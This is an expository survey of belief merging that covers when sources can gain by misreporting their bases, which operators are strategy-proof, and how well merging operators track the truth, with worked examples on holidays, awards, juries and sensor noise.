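The results so far assume that the sources report what they really believe or want. Everaere and colleagues give an example in which a source can gain by lying. Marie, Alain and Pierre must decide whether their holiday will be long, whether to go to the seaside, and whether to go to the mountains. With the atomic propositions in that order, 110 means a long holiday at the seaside only.

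- Marie accepts 000 (a short holiday at home), 001 (a short one in the mountains) and 111 (a long one with both).
- Alain accepts 001 and 110.
- Pierre accepts 000 and 110.

There is no constraint, and the friends merge their wishes by sum with Hamming distance. Marie can report honestly or leave 111 out:

| State | Alain | Pierre | Marie, honest | Total, honest | Marie, without 111 | Total, without 111 |
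|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If Marie is honest, the result allows 000, 001 and 110, so she may end up on a long seaside holiday that she does not want. If she leaves out 111, the result allows only 000 and 001, and she accepts both. The lie works because 111 and 110 differ only in whether the friends visit the mountains, so accepting 111 puts 110 within one change of her wishes. She gives up nothing by leaving out 111, because it is not in the result even when she is honest.

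But Marie has to know what the others want. If Alain accepted only 111 and Pierre only 110, telling the truth would give 111, while the same lie would produce a tie between 111 and 110.

### When does a lie pay?

In an election, each ballot ranks the candidates, so we can tell which winner a voter prefers. A base contains no such ranking, and the merged result may mix acceptable and unacceptable states. Everaere and colleagues therefore define *satisfaction indexes*, which compute a source's satisfaction from its true base K and the merged base. They concentrate on three:

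| Index | Value | Marie, honest | Marie, lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak drastic | 1 if the result is consistent with K, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong drastic | 1 if K follows from the result, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic | The share of the result's models that are models of K | 2/3 | 1 |

An operator is *strategy-proof* for an index if no source can raise the index's value by reporting a false base, whatever the constraint and the other bases. An operator that always gives a consistent result and is strategy-proof for the probabilistic index is also strategy-proof for the other two.

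Each index rests on an assumption about what the source wants. Suppose one source believes a, another believes b, and the merged result is "a and b". If the first source reports "a and not-b" instead, merging by sum with Hamming distance gives just a, which is what that source believes. Some definitions, including those of Chopra and colleagues, count this as manipulation because the result is now more similar to the source's beliefs. Everaere and colleagues object that the source would have to value its ignorance about b, which makes little sense if it takes part to learn something.

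### Which operators are safe

With the drastic distance, every combining function gives an operator that is strategy-proof for all three indexes. An honest report puts the acceptable states at distance 0 and the others at distance 1, the lowest and highest possible values. A lie can therefore only worsen the scores of acceptable states and improve those of unacceptable ones.

Sum with Hamming distance is strategy-proof for all three indexes if the lying source's true base is complete. Such a source accepts only one state, x. Its honest report gives x an advantage over any rival y equal to the distance between x and y. By the triangle inequality, no other report can give x a larger advantage over y. The result therefore holds for sum with any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality.

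A source that accepts several states, like Marie, may gain by hiding some of them. For sum with such a distance and either drastic index, Everaere and colleagues prove that if any lie helps a source, so does claiming to accept just one of the states it really accepts. If Marie had named only the short holiday in the mountains, the result would have been 001 alone. With any distance-based operator and any of the three indexes, a source never gains by claiming to accept states it doesn't in addition to all those it does. The group would therefore prevent these manipulations if it could stop sources from hiding states they accept.

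The definition also covers reports that are hardly lies. In the example with the bulb and two switches, the source that believes the left switch is off can turn the result "both on" into a tie by reporting "both off". This is manipulation under the weak drastic index, although the source has only combined its belief with the constraint.

The table shows when each operator is strategy-proof. "No" means that a source can benefit from lying even with two sources, no constraint, and a complete true base for the lying source. C1, C3, C4 and C5 are the formula-based operators, which work with maximal consistent subsets of the sources' formulas.

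| Operator | Weak drastic | Strong drastic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function, drastic distance | Always | Always | Always |
| Sum, Hamming distance | If the true base is complete, or there are two sources and no constraint | As for weak drastic | If the true base is complete |
| Gmax, Hamming distance | No | Only with a complete true base, two sources and no constraint | No |
| C1 | Always | Always | No |
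| C3 | If there is no constraint | If there is no constraint | No |
| C4 | No | No | No |
| C5 | If there is no constraint, or the true base is complete | If there is no constraint | No |

C1 is strategy-proof for the weak drastic index because its result is always consistent with any base that is compatible with the constraint. Every operator that satisfies IC0 and the consensus postulate CO is strategy-proof for the same reason, since CO requires this consistency.

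With C4, a source can sometimes break a tie in its favour without lying, by repeating a belief in different words. C1 has a milder form of this problem on the probabilistic index. When "a and b" is merged with its negation, the result allows all four states, a quarter of which the first source accepts. If that source lists a and b separately, the result is "a or b", and the share rises to a third. If the group turns each base into a single conjunction before merging, C4 becomes sum with the drastic distance, which is safe from manipulation. C1 can still be manipulated on the probabilistic index when there are more than two sources.

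In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere and colleagues show that quota operators, which keep the states that satisfy enough sources, are also strategy-proof. Gmin operators are not strategy-proof in general.

### Fairness and exaggeration

Gmax gives priority to the source that is furthest from the result, so a source can gain by appearing to be further away than it is. Suppose one parent wants their child to take up exactly one of piano and football, and the other wants the child to do both. With the propositions in that order, their bases have the models {10, 01} and {11}. The first parent can tell the truth or claim to want neither activity:

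| State | Gmax list, honest | Gmax list, lying | Sum, honest | Sum, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 3 | **2** |
| 01 | **1, 0** | **1, 1** | **1** | **2** |
| 10 | **1, 0** | **1, 1** | **1** | **2** |
| 11 | **1, 0** | 2, 0 | **1** | **2** |

Under Gmax, the lie removes 11 from the result, so the child takes up exactly one activity, as the first parent wanted. Under sum, the lie adds 00 to the result and makes that parent worse off.

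Even a source with a complete base can gain by exaggerating under Gmax. If one source wants 001 and another wants 111, merging their honest reports gives the midpoints, 011 and 101. If the first source claims to want 000 instead, the result contains every state except 000 and 111, so it includes 001.

Everaere and colleagues conclude that arbitration operators are more open to manipulation than majority operators. An arbitration operator favors results close to every base, so a small change in one base can change the whole result, whereas a majority operator often ignores bases far from the majority. Both classes have exceptions. Summing the squares of Hamming distances gives a majority operator, yet both of the lies just described also work under it. Squared distances violate the triangle inequality, so the theorem about complete bases does not apply to this operator. Gmax with the drastic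 distance is an arbitration operator and is strategy-proof, but only because it is the same operator as sum with the drastic distance.

### Near misses

The drastic distance is safe from lying only if a source considers all unacceptable results equally bad. The *Dalal index* does not make this assumption. It is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest Hamming distance between a model of K and a model of the result, and n is the number of atomic propositions.

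Suppose a foundation must fund at least one of three projects. One trustee wants to fund none, and the other wants to fund the first two. Under the drastic distance, the first trustee's honest report has no effect because the constraint excludes it, so the foundation funds the first two projects. If that trustee claims to want only the third project, funding only the third ties with funding the first two. This false report raises the trustee's Dalal index from 1/3 to 2/3.

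Everaere and colleagues prove that sum and Gmax, with either drastic or Hamming distance, are not strategy-proof for the Dalal index, even when there are only two sources and both have complete bases. The formula-based operators also fail. They consider the three original indexes better suited to beliefs, because a result that is close to a source's beliefs but contradicts them is still wrong from that source's point of view. For goals, partial success is often worth having. For example, a trustee who wants to save money would rather fund one project than two. The common claim that the drastic distance is strategy-proof therefore gives little reassurance for goals.

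### Lying about single questions

A group often needs an answer to each question, but the merged base may have several models that disagree. Haret and Wallner (2019), in *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs*, study groups that use a fixed rule to decide. Under the *skeptical* rule, the group accepts an atomic proposition if it is true in every model of the result, and under the *credulous* rule, if it is true in at least one.

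In one example, four people decide which of the candidates a, b and c should receive an award, and at least one must. The first wants b but not a, the second wants a and exactly one of the others, and the third wants b, and also c if a receives the award. The fourth wants only a. With Hamming distance and sum aggregation, the result allows either b alone or both a and b, so under the skeptical rule only b receives the award. If the fourth person claims to want only a and c, the result allows either a and c or all three, so a and c receive it.

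The fourth person's lie is not a gain under any of the three original indexes, because neither result is compatible with giving the award to *a* alone. Haret and Wallner instead count the propositions on which the group's accepted list differs from the source's own, and the lie reduces that count from two to one.

The drastic distance is also open to manipulation by this measure. Suppose five people are deciding whether to buy a printer and a scanner. Two want neither, two want only the printer, and the fifth wants both. Under the drastic distance, "neither" ties with "only the printer", so under the skeptical rule the group buys nothing. If the fifth person claims to want only the printer, the group buys it. Under sum with Hamming distance, the group buys the printer without any lie, since three of the five want it.

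Haret and Wallner prove that Gmax and the largest distance are open to such lies with either distance measure and any number of sources from three up, even if all bases are complete and there is no constraint. Only sum with Hamming distance is safe under these restrictions, and it stops being safe if any of them is relaxed. Incomplete bases still have some protection when there is no constraint. If more than half of all the sources imply an atomic proposition, one source outside that majority cannot remove it from the result.

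They also consider a source that wants a particular proposition accepted or rejected, whatever it believes. All the operators they test are manipulable by this standard. But the proof relies on close votes, in which a source that does not believe the proposition gets it accepted by changing its report. This matters if somebody has bribed the source, but otherwise it shows only that reports can affect the result.

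Under sum with Hamming distance, deciding whether a source can lie to stop the group from skeptically accepting a given proposition is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This protects little against lying in small cases, because whenever such a lie works, so does reporting some complete base, meaning one with exactly one model. With three atomic propositions, the liar has only eight such bases to try.

### Independence as a safeguard

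Haret and Wallner find only one case safe from manipulation, and it is also the only one in which merging satisfies independence. When the bases are complete and there is no constraint, merging by sum with Hamming distance is a majority vote on each atomic proposition separately. It therefore satisfies independence and monotonicity, which List and Dietrich proved are together equivalent to immunity from manipulation in judgement aggregation. A constraint that links the propositions removes this immunity.

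The contract case shows why the two theories can seem to disagree about complete bases. Complete bases are supposed to be safe from manipulation under sum, yet judge 3, who believed 010, could get a verdict of "not liable" by reporting 000. The honest result was a tie that included 010, and the lie changes it to 100, which excludes 010. The lie therefore lowers judge 3's satisfaction on the weak drastic and probabilistic indexes and leaves the strong drastic index at 0. Judgement aggregation still counts it as manipulation because it defines manipulation one proposition at a time. Merging removes the power to choose the questions, but a judge can still lie in this way.

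### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a general result about lying in voting. Suppose a rule takes the voters' rankings and selects exactly one of at least three options, and every option can win under some combination of rankings. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always one of a particular voter's favourites.

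The theorem does not apply directly to merging, because the sources submit bases instead of rankings and the result can contain several states. Everaere and colleagues point out that sum with the drastic distance is close to *approval voting*, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the most approved win. Voters who see candidates only as acceptable or unacceptable have nothing to gain from lying. Marie also saw only two kinds of holiday, but Hamming distance treated 110 as nearly acceptable to her because it was close to 111, so she could gain by lying to correct this. The trustee and the buyer of the printer had more than two levels of preference, which the drastic distance reduced to two.

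Chopra and colleagues show that if sources rank the states on a common numerical scale, conditions that rule out manipulation are consistent with their basic conditions for merging. Their answer to Arrow's theorem relied on the same kind of scale.

In *On manipulation in merging epistemic states*, Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2023) study agents that have full epistemic states but no such scale. A ranking of states is not enough to define manipulation, since an agent who ranks x above y and y above z must still compare a result that allows x and z with one that allows only y. They therefore use a *belief lifting*, which extends an agent's preferences from states to formulas. They prove that, under some rationality conditions, a merging operator is manipulable for every well-behaved lifting unless it has a dictator or a *nominator*. In voting theory, a nominator is a voter whose favourite is always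 among the winners.

A nominator can be harmless, because every source is a nominator when the result allows every state that at least one source accepts, though such a result settles very little. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez also show that the presence of a dictator or nominator does not characterise strategy-proof operators, and it does not guarantee honesty. For instance, if a dictator is indifferent between all the states, the other agents' summed positions may decide the result, which gives those agents a reason to lie. Most of the concrete operators in the study are manipulable.

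Results of this kind depend on how one compares sets of states. *Manipulability in logic-based fusion of belief bases* (2019) compares liftings with satisfaction indexes for distance-based operators and finds that manipulability by lifting is sometimes the more general notion.

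## Whether merging finds the truth

Honest sources can be wrong, so a merged base can represent them perfectly and still be false. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) therefore distinguishes two aims. Under the *synthesis view*, the merged base should represent the sources as well as possible, while under the *epistemic view* it should come as close as possible to the true state of the world.

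Only the synthesis view makes sense for goals. If some co-owners want a swimming pool and others do not, there is no true goal for the group to discover, so testing whether an operator finds the truth makes sense only for merging beliefs. The nine IC postulates do not distinguish beliefs from goals, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider them sensible for both.

### From juries to merged bases

The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The majority of three voters is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. With eleven voters the figure is 75.3%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the group does worse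 than a single voter, and the majority of eleven is right only 24.7% of the time.

Sources in merging face more than two possibilities and often leave several open. In 2001 Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's jury theorem to any number of options, with each voter naming one. If each voter is more likely to name the true option than any particular false one, the option with the most votes in a large group is almost certainly true. Everaere and colleagues extended the theorem again to sources that leave several possibilities open.

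Let p be the probability that a source's base allows the true state, and Q the highest probability that it allows any particular false state. The theorem requires p to be greater than Q, though p can be well below one half. A high p alone is not enough, because a source that allows every state always allows the true one but gives no information. The theorem also assumes that all sources have the same probabilities and err independently. By the law of large numbers, as sources are added, the share that allows the true state approaches p, and the share that allows any particular false state approaches a value no higher than Q. Once every share differs from its long-run value by less than half the gap between p and Q, more sources allow the true state than any false one.

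Merging by sum with the drastic distance is the same as approval voting, since both choose the state that the most sources allow. It therefore identifies the truth in the long run. Gmin does too, with any distance, because it first compares how many sources are at distance 0 and uses the other distances only to break ties.

Sum and Gmax with Hamming distance both fail the test. Suppose Ann and Bob both came to a meeting, and each witness reports "both" with probability 0.4, "neither" with probability 0.3 and "only Bob" with probability 0.3, so the truth is the most common report. With many witnesses, about 40% place Ann at the meeting and about 70% place Bob there, so sum selects "only Bob". Gmax does too, because "only Bob" differs from any report about at most one person, while every other state differs from some report about both.

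These witnesses are wrong about Ann more often than right, which the theorem's conditions allow. If the sources are usually right about each atomic proposition, Hamming distance does much better.

The theorem doesn't specify how many sources are needed, so Everaere and colleagues simulated merging by sum with the drastic distance, using 1,000 random profiles for each setting. With seven atomic propositions and p = 0.9, identifying the true state 90% of the time took 40 sources if each false state had a probability of 0.6 of being allowed, 230 if it was 0.8, and 800 if it was 0.85. The gap between p and the probability for false states mattered more than the level of either. With ten atomic propositions, p = 0.7 and a probability of 0.4 for each false state, fewer than 50 sources could identify the true state among 1,024. The simulated sources differ from most real beliefs because each false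 state enters a base by a separate random draw. In the first setting, a base therefore allows about 77 of the 128 states, with no pattern to them.

### Which errors suit which operator

The jury theorem concerns what happens as a group grows. With a fixed set of reports, one can instead ask which state of the world would make those reports most probable. A rule that always selects this state is a *maximum likelihood estimator*. Which rule does this depends on how the sources err.

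In the simplest case every source has a complete base over m atomic propositions. It gets each one wrong with the same probability ε, below one half, and all errors are independent. If the true state is ω, a particular report at Hamming distance d from ω has d errors and m − d correct answers, so its probability is

ε^d (1 − ε)^(m − d) = (1 − ε)^m × (ε / (1 − ε))^d

To get the probability of all n reports, multiply these together. With D for the sum of the distances from ω to the reports, the product is

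(1 − ε)^(mn) × (ε / (1 − ε))^D

The first factor is the same for every ω. The fraction ε / (1 − ε) is less than 1, so the product is largest where D is smallest, and merging by sum with Hamming distance selects exactly the most probable states. If ε is 0.2, each additional contradicted answer makes a state a quarter as probable. A constraint only removes candidates, as long as it does not also affect how the sources err.

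Other kinds of error favour other operators. For complete bases, the correspondence is as follows:

| How each source errs | Operator that selects the most probable state |
|---|---|
| It slips on each atomic proposition independently | Sum, Hamming distance |
| It is exactly right, or else reports any false state with equal probability | Sum, drastic distance |
| It is often slightly wrong, but each further step from the truth is far rarer than the last | Sum of high powers of Hamming distance, and in the extreme case Gmax |

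In the second row, a source must be more likely to report the true state than any particular false one.

The choice of distance matters a great deal in practice. Suppose 101 sources each judge ten atomic propositions and get each right with probability 0.6. Sum with Hamming distance takes a majority on each proposition, which is right about 98% of the time, so all ten answers are right about four times in five. A single report is entirely right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Usually at most one of the 101 sources gives the true state, so the drastic distance, which counts only exact matches, has almost no matches to count. It would still find the truth eventually, but it would need thousands of sources.

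*Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2020) treats bases that allow several states. In one of its models, each source misjudges each state with the same probability p below one half, either excluding the true state or allowing a false one. A source whose base allows k states has made k − 1 errors if the true state is among them and k + 1 if it is not. Each source that allows a state therefore makes it more probable by the same factor, ((1 − p)/p)², which is about 5.4 when p is 0.3. The most probable state is the one that the most sources allow, so the best operator is again sum with the drastic distance.

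Everaere and colleagues' other model is meant for noisy sensors. A state at Hamming distance d from the truth enters a base with probability p^(d+1), and they conclude that merging by summed Hamming distance is the maximum likelihood estimator. But their proof uses only the state in each base that is nearest to the candidate, though the other states are also evidence. Suppose a single source allows 00, 01 and 10. Merging returns all three, but under this model the most probable truth is 00 alone, since the other two states are each one change from it and two changes from each other. The argument for Hamming distance is therefore secure for complete bases with independent errors, but less so for incomplete ones.

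In simulations with ten atomic propositions, both operators recovered the true state more than 90% of the time from as few as 30 bases when noise was low.

Maximum likelihood also supports some of the IC postulates. If the sources err independently, the probability of two groups' reports together is the product of the probabilities of each group's reports. A state that maximizes the probability of each group's reports therefore maximizes the probability of the combined reports, which gives IC5. Any state that ties with it must also be best for both groups, which gives IC6. Everaere and colleagues derive IC0, IC1, IC7 and IC8 for every error model. They also derive IC3 when the sources are equally reliable, since otherwise it matters which source gave which report. IC2 and IC4 do not follow.

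They also prove that for any distance, adding up powers of the distances is optimal under some error model, and so is Gmax. This is a weak recommendation, because they construct the error model to fit the operator. But it does show that when the aim is truth, the choice between sum and Gmax depends on the sources, and Gmax is right only for sources that almost never make large errors.

### Right verdicts and right reasons

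Each judge in the contract case infers the verdict from the two premises, so a judge's errors on the three propositions are not independent. Pigozzi and Hartmann (2006), in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking*, tested merging with judges who reason this way. In their model, each premise is true with probability q, each judge is right about each premise with probability p, and these events are all independent. They computed how often merging by sum with Hamming distance finds the truth for groups of 3 to 51 judges, and compared it with the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures.

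For three judges, merging did better than every other procedure. In larger groups, the premise-based procedure was slightly better when the judges were highly competent, the conclusion-based procedure gave the right verdict more often when they were incompetent, and merging was best when their competence was in between.

With three judges, merging does better than the premise-based procedure only because of how ties are counted. The two methods differ only in the discursive dilemma, where merging gives a three-way tie, and Pigozzi and Hartmann count a tie as a success if the truth is among the tied states. By that measure, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, merging finds the right verdict for the right reasons 46.1% of the time, against 42.0% for the premise-based procedure. If the court broke ties at random, merging would do so only 41.3% of the time.

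The good results at middling competence also call for caution. A court that uses merging finds liability less readily than one that uses the premise-based procedure, and this helps whenever liability is rare. When q is 0.2, both premises are true only 4% of the time, so a court that never found anyone liable would be right in 96% of cases.

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, placed the three procedures on one scale by multiplying the distance on the conclusion by a weight t. When t = 0, only the premises count, and t = 1 gives merging with Hamming distance. As t grows without limit, the result becomes that of the conclusion-based procedure.

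Suppose there are two premises and both are true. In a large group, a share p of the members accepts each premise, and a share p² accepts both and therefore the conclusion. The group accepts the conclusion if

(2p − 1) + t(2p² − 1) > 0

This gives the competence that each procedure needs:

| Procedure | Weight t | Members must be right about each premise with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 0 | 0.5 |
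| Merging by sum with Hamming distance | 1 | 0.618 |
| Conclusion-based | unlimited | 0.707 |

Merging and the conclusion-based procedure each have a competence threshold above 0.5. If members' competence is above 0.5 but below a procedure's threshold, that procedure rejects the conclusion in nearly every large group, whether the conclusion is true or not. With two premises, each with an even chance of being true, the procedure is then right 75% of the time, however many members join. Hartmann and colleagues give the same thresholds for any number of premises, but with three premises only a share p³ of members accepts a true conclusion, and the threshold rises to about 0.68 for merging and 0.79 for the conclusion-based procedure.

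In small groups with low competence, the premise-based procedure accepts too many conclusions. If each of the three judges in the contract case is right about a premise with probability 0.6, and each premise had an even chance beforehand, a two-to-one vote for a premise makes it 60% likely. When both premises pass by that margin, they are both true with probability 0.36. That is more than any other combination, but the defendant is still probably not liable. With seven judges who accept each premise by five votes to two, each premise is 77% likely and liability is 60% likely. The best complete account of the case can therefore differ from the best answer on liability alone, but the two agree once there is enough evidence.

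Hartmann and colleagues checked the advantage of a low t in several ways:

- **Unequal costs.** With eleven members and p = q = 0.7, they penalised a false acceptance more heavily than a false rejection. A low t still gave the best expected result.
- **Connected premises.** When the two premises were correlated, a low t remained best for seven members with a competence of 2/3. With a competence of 3/5, a weight of about 1 did slightly better.
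- **An ideal observer.** They compared the procedures with a Bayesian decision-maker who knows p and q and computes the probability of the conclusion from all the votes. With eleven members and q = 0.7, the premise-based procedure came very close to this optimum.

In practice the Bayesian observer has to guess how competent the members are. Overestimating their competence was fairly harmless, because the observer then follows the majority on each premise, but underestimating it made the verdicts very unreliable.

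Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) likewise found that a premise-based procedure tracks the truth better than its rivals, though it is not always easy to implement. These results assume that members learn about the conclusion only through the premises, but the warehouse employees' stock count gave them separate evidence that a delivery was missing. The comparisons also cover only members who answer every question. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* addresses cases where some members do not.

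### Merging the evidence instead

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects to merging judgements at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 2009 that a group should merge its members' evidence, derive degrees of belief from the merged evidence, and then use decision theory to reach judgements based on those degrees of belief and the group's values. In *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence* (2015), he argues that a Bayesian theory of judgement needs a procedure for merging evidence.

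A vote on judgements can miss what the combined evidence shows. Suppose an illness has a probability of 10%, and three doctors each notice a different symptom. Each symptom independently multiplies the odds of the illness by four. One symptom raises the probability to 31%, so each doctor judges that the patient is probably not ill, and the vote is unanimous. All three symptoms together raise it to 88%. A vote can also overstate the evidence. If a hundred doctors have read the same faulty laboratory report, their judgements amount to one piece of evidence, and the jury theorem does not apply because their errors are not independent.

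The objection is weaker against belief merging than against voting on a fixed list of questions, since a base can contain the evidence itself. But propositional bases do not record how strongly one fact supports another, so merging alone could not produce the 88%. People also often cannot share their evidence. For example, a judge who distrusts a witness's manner may be able to report only the distrust.

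### When nobody knows who is reliable

The results so far assume equally reliable sources or known error rates. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, uses an example to argue against treating unknown reliability as equal reliability. Two sources grade three scenarios from 0 (most likely) to 3 (least likely):

| Scenario | Source 1 | Source 2 | Total, equal weights | Total, source 1 counts double |
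|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

If we do not know how reliable the sources are and treat them as equal, B is the only result. If we then learn that source 1 is twice as reliable, B and C tie. More information has led to a weaker conclusion, and Liberatore takes this as a sign that the first conclusion was unwarranted. The argument is not decisive, because new information often overturns a sensible default. But it shows that B depends on the unchecked assumption that the sources are equally reliable.

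If the group instead allows every set of positive weights, as Liberatore proposes, all three scenarios remain in the result. A wins if source 2 is more than twice as reliable as source 1, C wins in the reverse case, and B wins in between. But the method would exclude B, the compromise, if its grades were 2 and 2, because the more reliable source's favourite would then have a lower total whatever the weights.

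With the drastic distance, this method gives the same result as taking the maximal consistent subsets of the sources' bases, which ignores how many sources hold a belief. Liberatore defends ignoring the number when the sources' reliability is unknown, since one source may be more reliable than all the others together. For example, many people believe Napoleon was short, but a single good historian is enough to cast doubt on it.

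The drawback is that the majority postulate fails, however large the majority. With Hamming distance, IC8 fails too, and the number of sets of weights to consider can grow exponentially with the size of the input. Liberatore also proves that limiting the weights restores the majority postulate. For instance, if no source can be more than five times as reliable as another, six sources that assert a fact always outweigh one that denies it under the drastic distance. A group can therefore trust a large enough majority without knowing how reliable each source is, provided it knows roughly how far their reliability can differ.
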